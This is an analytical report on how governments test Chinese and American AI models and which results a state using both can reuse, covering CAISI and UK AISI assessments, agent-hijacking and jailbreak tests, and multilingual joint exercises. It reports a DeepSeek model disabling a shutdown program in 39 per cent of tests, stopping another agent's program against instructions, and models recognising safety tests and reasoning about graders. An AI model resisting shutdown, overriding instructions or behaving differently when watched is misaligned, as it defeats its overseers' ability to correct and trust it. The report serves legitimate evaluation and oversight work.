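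CAISI's mandate also mixes measurement with promotion. It includes evaluating "adversary" systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's new name.

Political control has also affected when results appear. In the Just Security essay, a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. A state relying on those results would have used R1 for months without them.

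The harshest public criticism came from Eric Hartford, an open-source developer, whose *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the report a "political hit piece". Hartford has a stake in the argument because he makes and distributes models without the usual refusals, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

He objects that outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks. That is true, but developers can't have trained their models on private questions. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with American models that were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks, some of them private, before seeing the results, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Training on public questions is only one possible reason for such a gap. Daily Security Review's *NIST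 Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that NIST attributed similar discrepancies in 2025 to differences in agent set-ups, token budgets and tools, and to chance.

CAISI compared DeepSeek with one open-weight American model, gpt-oss, so Hartford's further claim that it included no other open models is wrong. But one model is a limited basis for comparison. Adding Meta's Llama or models from the French company Mistral would have helped show whether weak safeguards are specific to DeepSeek or common among open models.

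He is right that CAISI did not test American models for American bias, and this omission matters most to a hedging state. CAISI ran the American models on its questions about Chinese narratives, but however rigorous that test was, Malaysia or India could not learn from the results whether GPT-5 leans towards Washington's account of a trade dispute.

Hartford is also right that the report contains no evidence of a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights. CAISI did not claim to have found one, and ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to look for hidden triggers.

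CAISI's later reports give some reason to trust its measurements despite the politics around them, because the reports include results favourable to Chinese developers. In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 per cent less than V3.1 for similar performance. In 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. If CAISI only wanted to discourage the use of Chinese AI, it could have left out the 2026 comparison.

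### Kimi K2 Thinking and censorship by language

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation five weeks later. CAISI described it as the most capable model from a Chinese developer when it was released, but behind the leading American models.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
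| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

CAISI described K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That description fits the two models' equal scores on Cybench better than K2 Thinking's lead of nearly 14 points on CVE-Bench. K2 Thinking also had the highest score of all seven models on SMT 2025, a high-school mathematics contest. A state choosing a model for statistical work could judge it more favourably than CAISI did from the same results.

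The political test used a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, about 7 per cent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Its score in Chinese was close to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

Testing K2 Thinking only in English would have missed most of its slant. The Chinese-language result matters more to Singapore and Malaysia, which have many Chinese speakers, than to most of CAISI's American readers. The Arabic result is somewhat reassuring for the UAE, although CAISI's questions were about Chinese politics, not Gulf politics.

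CAISI warns that K2 Thinking's 26 per cent in Chinese is not directly comparable with V3.1's 12 per cent, because it expanded its set of questions between the two tests. The scores therefore do not show that censorship doubled within months. K2 Thinking was about as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese and less censored in English, so the evidence does not support the Just Security essay's claim that CAISI has found the alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no political test.

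According to Just Security, Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek's R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, a subject CAISI had little reason to test. The American security company CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A government that tests its coding assistant only on neutral tasks could miss this effect.

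### How CAISI sets up a comparison

CAISI published its fullest account of its methods in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on rented servers, but used the American models through online services. It did not test the Chinese developers' own services, and it warns that doing so could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

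A model's trained tendency to refuse is a model-level safeguard, while a filter the provider adds around the model is a system-level one. For capability tests, CAISI had the system-level filters on the American models switched off to measure the most the models could do. For security and safeguard tests, it left the filters on, as they would be for a customer. The Chinese models had no added filters in either kind of test, since a user who downloads the weights gets none.

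This is a reasonable design, but a ministry that hosts GLM-5.2 would normally add filters. CAISI's safeguard results therefore compare the bare model with a complete American product. Singapore's GovTech, which already has filtering software, would need to test GLM-5.2 with that software running.

GLM-5.2's results were mixed, but better than DeepSeek's. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, across four attacker tasks and three routes (email, calendar entries and documents), and none succeeded. Against attacks that an automated system had adapted to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. Chinese developers' models now differ in how easily they can be hijacked, so DeepSeek's poor results in 2025 do not describe all of them.

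GLM-5.2 also refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests from CAISI. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose. An evaluator who used only openly malicious requests would have overrated its safeguards. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

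Small choices in how a test is run can noticeably change a score. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt format that Z.ai had supplied, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's published results before relying on its own installation of the model. Any state that runs a downloaded model should make the same check.

To combine many benchmarks into one score, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that the model solves the task is

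pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then rescales the ability estimates so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In the April test, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has odds of solving a task that are 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

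The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability across every kind of task. This assumption works reasonably well when the number comes from many different benchmarks, as V4 Pro's did.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. According to Just Security, it was UK AISI's first standalone assessment of a Chinese model. The two institutes had results within a week of the launch, so the long delay over R1 was not technically necessary.

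One of the two main tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and the model tries to turn each flaw into the most powerful exploit it can. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks in June.

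K3's score of 32 per cent includes partial progress towards breaking into the browser, so it is not the share of tasks in which K3 succeeded. CAISI explains in the GLM-5.2 report that ExploitBench awards up to 16 "flags" per flaw, from reaching the faulty code up to running any program the attacker wants. The 41 flaws therefore offer 656 flags, and 32 per cent is about 210 of them. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

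The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. But the one success shows that K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once it has initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run ministry should be harder to break into.

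Four choices affect the comparison with American models.

The institutes placed K3 "significantly below" the most recent models with strong cyber abilities. In CAISI's report from earlier that month, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, while two publicly available models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored 40.7 and 38.1. By those figures, K3 was much closer to the publicly available American models than to Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the two reports gave different scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4 in one and 24 in the other, and neither explains the difference.

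The American models again had their system-level filters off. K3's own safeguards were on, but they never stopped it from attempting an attack. Turning the filters off is the right way to compare the models' capabilities, but it exaggerates the difference for an ordinary criminal, who would face the American filters but could download K3 without any.

Both tests support the same conclusion, but K3's combined cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings draw on more tasks in more areas. The institutes say this makes K3's rating less certain, and they give it a wider margin of error. Since every ExploitBench task concerns V8, the rating also depends on K3's skill with one piece of software. Unusual skill at attacking cloud accounts, for instance, would not raise the rating.

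The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not describe. The weights were not yet public, so they could not download the model and run all the tests. They updated the assessment on 12 August, but K3's overall rating was still based on one benchmark.

The assessment is more restrained than the 2025 DeepSeek announcement. It includes no statement from a minister, and it presents the limits of the simulated network alongside the results. Separately, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3 and had used advanced chips in Thailand, according to Just Security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models. The joint test neither supports nor contradicts these accusations, because it measured what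 K3 can do, not how Moonshot made it.

An essay in Just Security argues for more tests of Chinese models, done with allies and published quickly, partly because Beijing would find it harder to dismiss restrictions based on evidence as protectionism. It also proposes standing joint assessments that could extend to bodies in countries such as India. A state that uses both American and Chinese models would get better data by taking part, but the United States could base a ban on its results, and Chinese developers would know that.

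UK AISI's work offers a partial check on CAISI's. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Both institutes found GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but UK AISI found it level only with the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. Agreement between two institutes makes a measurement more convincing, although Britain is not neutral between the United States and China.

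### Chinese tests and published results

China requires companies to register and test their models. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the country's AI rules the most extensive and detailed in the world. The early rules mainly aimed to control information online. Regulators have since used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and set strict rules for companion chatbots. Safeguards for AI agents are also emerging.

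A registered Chinese model has therefore passed a government test, but partly by criteria a foreign buyer may not share. A model could score well on political content by repeating the Chinese government's position, which CAISI would count against it. A hedging state would need separate scores for politics, cybersecurity and other subjects to use such a result.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, the body most like a Chinese AI institute, doesn't do this testing. It launched in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it did not appear set up to test frontier models itself.

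Several of the association's members run tests, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They test for risks ranging from content that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. A foreign institute that wants technical results should approach the member laboratories and use the association for introductions.

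Chinese developers publish little about safety. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and some disclosure but no model-specific result for the other 13.

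The count gives every release equal weight, whether it is a minor variant from 2022 or a flagship from 2026. SemiAnalysis also notes that companies may have tested their models privately. Even so, a ministry about to install a Chinese model will usually find no safety report from the developer.

No outside body is publicly known to have tested a Chinese frontier model before its first release, although CAISI and UK AISI have tested American ones before release. The joint K3 test came closest, since it appeared after the launch but before the weights were due. In August 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company meant to use the delay to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. A developer's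 own tests can't replace an outside evaluation.

Giving outside testers early access would not guarantee their independence either. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers anywhere who give testers non-public access usually do so under private contracts and can influence when the tests happen, what they cover and what the testers publish.

The most detailed public test by an independent Chinese group is from Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October 2026 it ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) calls this an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group.

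Fangcun found the model safer than earlier V4 versions in several respects, including in blackmail scenarios. But when the model was warned that a program was about to shut it down, it disabled that program in 39 per cent of tests. The figure fell to 2 per cent when the model had explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. During another long task, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

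The drop from 39 to 2 per cent is useful to any agency that deploys the model, since adding an instruction is easy. A rate of 2 per cent would still be too high for an agent that controls something important. AsiaOne gives no comparable figures for American models, so Fangcun's results don't show that DeepSeek's model is worse than its competitors.

DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, computing power or special access. The group used the public API, which protected its independence but limited what it could examine. A foreign government could have run the same tests on the same terms.

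Anthropic (2026) ran one set of misbehaviour simulations on both countries' models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude. This allows a better comparison than two separate studies would. But Anthropic competes with the other developers, so a hedging state should treat the rankings as a reason to run its own comparison.

### Models that recognise tests

Fangcun cautioned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Neo Research, a private laboratory in Singapore, had measured this in June 2026 on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai). It used a test from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation, and looked for signs that the model recognised the situation as a test.

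Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent for "evaluation awareness", the ability to detect a safety test, and GLM 5.1 scored 39 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that summarised the findings, gives 17 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and says the researchers linked the low score to weaker reasoning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 per cent. Chinese models' scores had risen from almost nothing in a few months, so evaluation awareness is better seen as something that comes with greater ability than as a trait peculiar to Chinese models.

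K3 continued the trend on a different measure. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* examined 2,544 of the model's runs on a benchmark and found that K3 referred to the evaluation set-up in about 61 per cent of them, compared with 28 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. K3 often reasoned about what a grader would want, sometimes when there was no grader.

Accounts of the 60 per cent figure differ. The Next Web says that in these cases Kimi recognised the test and adjusted its response. Chow says only that Kimi recognised the test, and quotes the laboratory's founder, Clement Neo, as saying that tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour" of a model after deployment as a result. The cautious reading is that Neo Research showed that Kimi recognised tests, but that the effect on its behaviour is less certain.

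A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of test runs and recognises a share r of them as tests. In the worst case it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one, so all the misbehaviour comes from the remaining runs. Its rate in those runs is then

b = m ÷ (1 − r)

If a model recognises 60 per cent of runs as tests and misbehaves only in the others, a misbehaviour rate of 4 per cent across all runs means it misbehaves in 10 per cent of the runs it doesn't recognise. If recognition has no effect on its behaviour, that rate is 4 per cent. An evaluator can't tell from the overall score alone which case applies.

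Test recognition can also change how models rank. A model that recognises 17 per cent of runs as tests and misbehaves in 5 per cent of all runs would misbehave in 5 to 6 per cent of the runs it does not recognise. For a model that recognises 80 per cent and misbehaves in 2 per cent, that rate could be anywhere from 2 to 10 per cent, so it might be the more dangerous model despite its better score. A state that compares American and Chinese models on such a test should therefore publish the recognition rates next to the scores, and bear in mind that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

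A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts some results less than others. When K3 completed a simulated attack, it showed that it had the ability to do so, whether or not it recognized the test. A model that recognizes a test could still deliberately underperform and get a falsely low capability score, but neither Neo Research's nor LatchBio's findings show that Kimi did this. Tests of honesty, obedience and willingness to cause harm are the most vulnerable to distortion, because they try to predict how a model will behave when it isn't being tested.

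### Which results a hedging state can reuse

The published government tests cover different questions, so even a state that accepted every result would have gaps.

| Model and date of test or report | Capability | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests | Political slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 to V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | English and Chinese |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Yes | No | No | English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic |
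| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Cyber and biology | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber only | No | During cyber tasks only | No |

Proof that a model can do something dangerous is the most reusable kind of result. K3's single success on the simulated network is as relevant to Malaysia as to Britain, and because K3's weights are public, no later update can remove the ability from copies people already hold. A government can use that finding to plan its cyber defences without repeating the test. K3's failure to achieve code execution on ExploitBench is a less durable finding, because someone may get more out of the same weights with better tools.

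A state can also reuse most of CAISI's capability scores for downloaded models, provided it uses the same version. Scores on GPQA or ExploitBench do not depend on which government runs the test. The state should first run one or two of the public benchmarks on its own installation. If it gets about the same scores as CAISI, it has a good reason to accept the rest and use its testers' time for other questions.

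Now that testers can use K3's weights, they need to redo its overall cyber rating on a wider set of tasks. ExploitBench is public, as is CAISI's collection of hacking challenges. CAISI's hijacking test, HijackEval, is not public, so a state would have to write its own version or ask for a copy.

A state needs to repeat hijacking and safeguard tests for each deployment, using its own filters, tools and languages. The published figures can help it decide what to test first. A ministry still running R1 should first test its agents for hijacking, while one running GLM-5.2 should start with requests that don't sound malicious. These tests are still needed when the state buys the model through an American cloud company. Microsoft once said it had tested R1, but according to Just Security, its documentation now says that models it doesn't sell directly, including the open-weight Chinese ones, "have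 not been evaluated by Microsoft".

A state that deploys both American and Chinese models has to do nearly all the testing for political slant itself. None of the published tests covers Malay, Tamil or Hindi, and none measures whether American models favour American positions. Estonia's example suggests that a small country can start with the subjects it knows best, such as its own history and borders, and put the same questions to every supplier's model.

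In each comparison, the American results are harder to check than the Chinese ones. Any state with enough hardware can rerun K3 to see whether it gets about as far through a simulated network. To check the American average of 28.5 steps, the state would need the American models with their filters switched off. The developers gave CAISI and UK AISI this access but have not offered it to any state that deploys both American and Chinese models.

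## Joint tests by national AI institutes and the comparability of results

A state that can't get deep access to American models on its own might share the work of testing with other governments. Singapore's institute and nine others belong to an international network that has published three joint exercises. The members mainly wanted to learn why competent teams get different results from the same model, so the exercises are more useful for their methods than for their scores.

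| Exercise | Models | Makers | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Multilingual test, 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Mistral (France), Google (US) | Singapore, with repeats by Australia and Japan |
| Agent test, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | "A" and "B" | Not disclosed | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
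| Agent test, July 2025: hacking | "E" and "F" | Not disclosed | Britain, the EU, Australia |

None of the named models is Chinese. The network withheld the names of the models in the agent test, so one may have been Chinese, but nobody can use those results to compare suppliers.

### The pilot with Llama

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in which teams from Singapore, Britain and the United States each tested Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, compared with 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States. On those figures, Llama made nearly three times as many mistakes in Singapore's test as in the American one.

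The teams shared their code and transcripts and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and cut off the model's reasoning at different lengths. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The model scored 73.3 with the British team's basic instructions and 77.5 with the Singaporean team's prompt, which added four worked examples. It scored 82.7 when the American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the prompt. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what the model can do.

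The American institute also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The testers gave the worked examples in English even when the question was in another language, so part of that gap may come from the test.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports in full. The exercise covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which yielded more than 6,000 translations. Another language model judged the answers, fluent speakers then reviewed them, and the human verdict counted when the two disagreed.

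On average, reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The network did not disclose which model was Mistral's and which was Google's. Both models' results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of their English results.

Some individual results were much worse than the averages. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points in a single category. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

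The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean. In the other four languages, including Malay, it disagreed on 5 per cent or less. They usually disagreed when the model began its answer with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because of the detail.

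Singapore based the results on one run per language, and most languages had few reviewers. A ministry could reasonably use the results to decide which languages to test first, but not to rank the two models.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others contained a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or were harmless requests that an agent could easily carry out unsafely, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password.

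The larger, closed-weight model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46. The smaller, open-weight model passed between 14 and 35 per cent, with a mean of 23. With 156 tasks, each rate has a margin of error of up to eight points either way, so small differences between languages mean little.

Some of the failures behind these low rates involved no harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless job and, in some tasks, if it couldn't operate the tools. In the English tests, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of harmless tasks. A more competent version of the same model could therefore get a better safety score without being any more cautious.

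This time Singapore used two automated judges. Depending on the language, the closed-weight judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the smaller open-weight judge on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human reviewers. A state that relied on these judges alone could therefore overrate a model's safety in most languages and underrate it in Mandarin.

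Britain led the hacking strand. Three teams ran two models on public sets of hacking exercises and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing a single tool made a significant difference. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, lowered one model's performance but not the other's.

One of the two models used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens in about 81 per cent of its failures on the harder benchmark, but doubling the budget barely helped. This result may not hold for newer models, which UK AISI and CAISI now test with budgets of 100 million tokens.

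The network does not appear to have run a fourth exercise. Adan and colleagues found none in their November 2026 study, and only the American and British institutes took part in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. Members have concentrated on written guidance instead. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as the next subject.

### What has to match

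That guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Together with the exercises, it gives a practical list of what two institutes must match, or at least record, before they compare scores.

| Condition | What to match or record | How it affected the joint tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact release, compression, and the company hosting it | The multilingual report names "Mistral Large" without a version |
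| System prompt | The standing instructions the model receives before the user's message | Singapore merged these with the jailbreak prompts, which made it less clear which instruction should win |
| Elicitation | Prompts, worked examples, reasoning effort, length limits | Llama scored anywhere from 73.3 to 82.7 on the same reading test |
| Tools | What the agent can use and how each tool behaves | A simulated GitHub search lacked common search syntax, which the agents kept trying to use |
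| Attempts | Number of tries, and how they combine into one score | About half the tasks in one hacking benchmark had mixed outcomes |
| Judge | Model or people, instructions, and checks against human verdicts | Two judges differed from people at different rates |
| Harm definitions | What counts as harmful, and under which country's law | Canadian reviewers found a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot invalid, because his copyright had expired in Canada |

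The first row matters because a laboratory that wanted to repeat the test would have to ask Singapore which model it had used. Vij and colleagues put both of their models at 20 to 30 billion parameters, but the Mistral Large weights available at the time had 123 billion.

Institutes should also record whether safeguards were on. They should keep full transcripts, since Singapore could not have found the cause of its low GSM8K score from the score alone.

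The network advises evaluators to mark answers in the same way every time, but says they needn't always give every model the same prompt. If a ministry wants to know which model works best with its existing software, it should keep the prompt fixed. If it wants to know how dangerous each model could be, it should look for the prompt that gets the best performance from each one, as CAISI did when it used Z.ai's own format for mathematics questions. Evaluators then need to put similar effort into prompting every model, or the one they know best will look the most capable.

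Tuning a prompt can also inflate a score if the evaluators tune it on the same questions they use for the reported score. The network suggests, as a starting point, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and keeping the rest for the final result.

The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and measurements of how a model tends to behave. A hedging state has the least published work to reuse in these areas, and differences in method probably matter most there.

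### One model with two scores

The hacking strand shows how the number of attempts matters. Model F had ten attempts at each of 79 exercises in the Intercode benchmark. On 45 of them, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

Suppose one institute counts an exercise as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, and another counts it only if all ten do. They agree about the other 34 exercises and disagree about these 45:

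45 ÷ 79 = 57 percentage points

The two institutes would report scores 57 points apart from identical transcripts.

Many institutes report a third figure, the average success rate per attempt. To see where it might fall, assume that Model F always solved 20 of the other 34 exercises, never solved 14, and succeeded half the time on the mixed ones:

- any success in ten: (20 + 45) ÷ 79 = 82 per cent
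- average attempt: (20 + 22.5) ÷ 79 = 54 per cent
- success every time: 20 ÷ 79 = 25 per cent

If CAISI reported the average score for one supplier's model and a Chinese laboratory reported the best of ten attempts for another's, the results could differ by 28 points even if the models were equally capable.

Each figure answers a sensible question. A criminal may need only one success, so the first is the best guide to the threat. A ministry that wants an agent to check its own systems every night needs one that works every time. For a single exercise with a success probability of *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

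1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 83 per cent after five attempts and 97 per cent after ten. If an institute publishes the outcome of every attempt, others can calculate whichever figure they need.

Changing the judge can have a similar effect, though its size is harder to predict. The disagreement rate of 18.9 per cent in Japanese means that the automated and human scores can differ by at most 18.9 points. If every disagreement went in the same direction, the judge's score would be too high or too low by that full amount. If half went each way, the two scores would be equal, even though the judge was wrong about nearly one answer in five. A state therefore needs to know, for each language, how often the judge was too lenient and how often too strict.

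### Who controls a joint test

The study by Adan and colleagues examines who had control in these exercises. Its framework, PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), divides power into two kinds. Design authority means deciding what to test and how, including the harms, metrics and scoring. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and model access that a test depends on, and setting the terms on which others may use them.

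Kenya gained some experience in designing tests but not in running them. Its role grew from reviewing Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise to writing ten fraud tasks and their tools for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

The researchers coded each institute's role in every exercise it joined, which produced 29 records. The lead institutes always ran the models. Kenya and Canada were the only members with no documented runs, so national income doesn't explain the pattern. Both may have preferred to specialise in language work, and the reports may leave out some of what they did.

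The study also covers 12 African evaluation projects. Only two teams, Uganda's Sunbird AI and the South African group behind the SAfriSenti benchmark, reached a high level of independence, and each had both kinds of authority. Teams with only design authority reached partial independence at most. The researchers acknowledge that this result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Sunbird's study needed only about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips, so the equipment doesn't have to be expensive.

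Who controls the automated judges may also affect how accurate they are. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network, and Kenya had no control over the judges, so the people most likely to notice the errors had the least power to correct them. The study can't show that this caused the errors.

Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand of the work. A hedging state should ask for both before it joins, along with the right to rerun the tests later. It can obtain most of the infrastructure authority over open-weight models by itself. For closed American models, an exercise gives it lasting control only if the developer agrees to continue access afterwards.

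### China's absence from the network

China is not a member and did not take part in any of the three exercises. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) says that China was left out at the start and is positioning its new AI safety association to join.

The United States would be an obstacle to admitting a Chinese institute to the network. CAISI founded it, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), and CAISI's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence makes a Chinese institute unlikely to be welcome.

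Chinese laboratories can use the network's methods even though China is not in the network, because the methods are mostly public. Foreign methods already have some influence in China. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards work, reports that a speaker at a meeting of China's AI standards committee said developers had historically taken their testing methods from abroad.

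### Chinese frameworks and benchmarks

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have produced the Chinese work closest to that of the British and American institutes. Their framework uses red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings that call for stronger precautions. Evaluators consider where a model will operate, who might misuse it, and what it would enable those users to do.

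Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed AI models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, although some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. An updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five of these areas with harder tests, including more complex cyberattacks.

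The network's joint exercises have dealt with more everyday harms, such as fraud, privacy violations and jailbreaks. Hacking is the main overlap, but the Shanghai results are reported as coloured zones, which can't be converted into success rates. To compare them with CAISI's results, a state would need the number of tasks, attempts and successes behind each colour.

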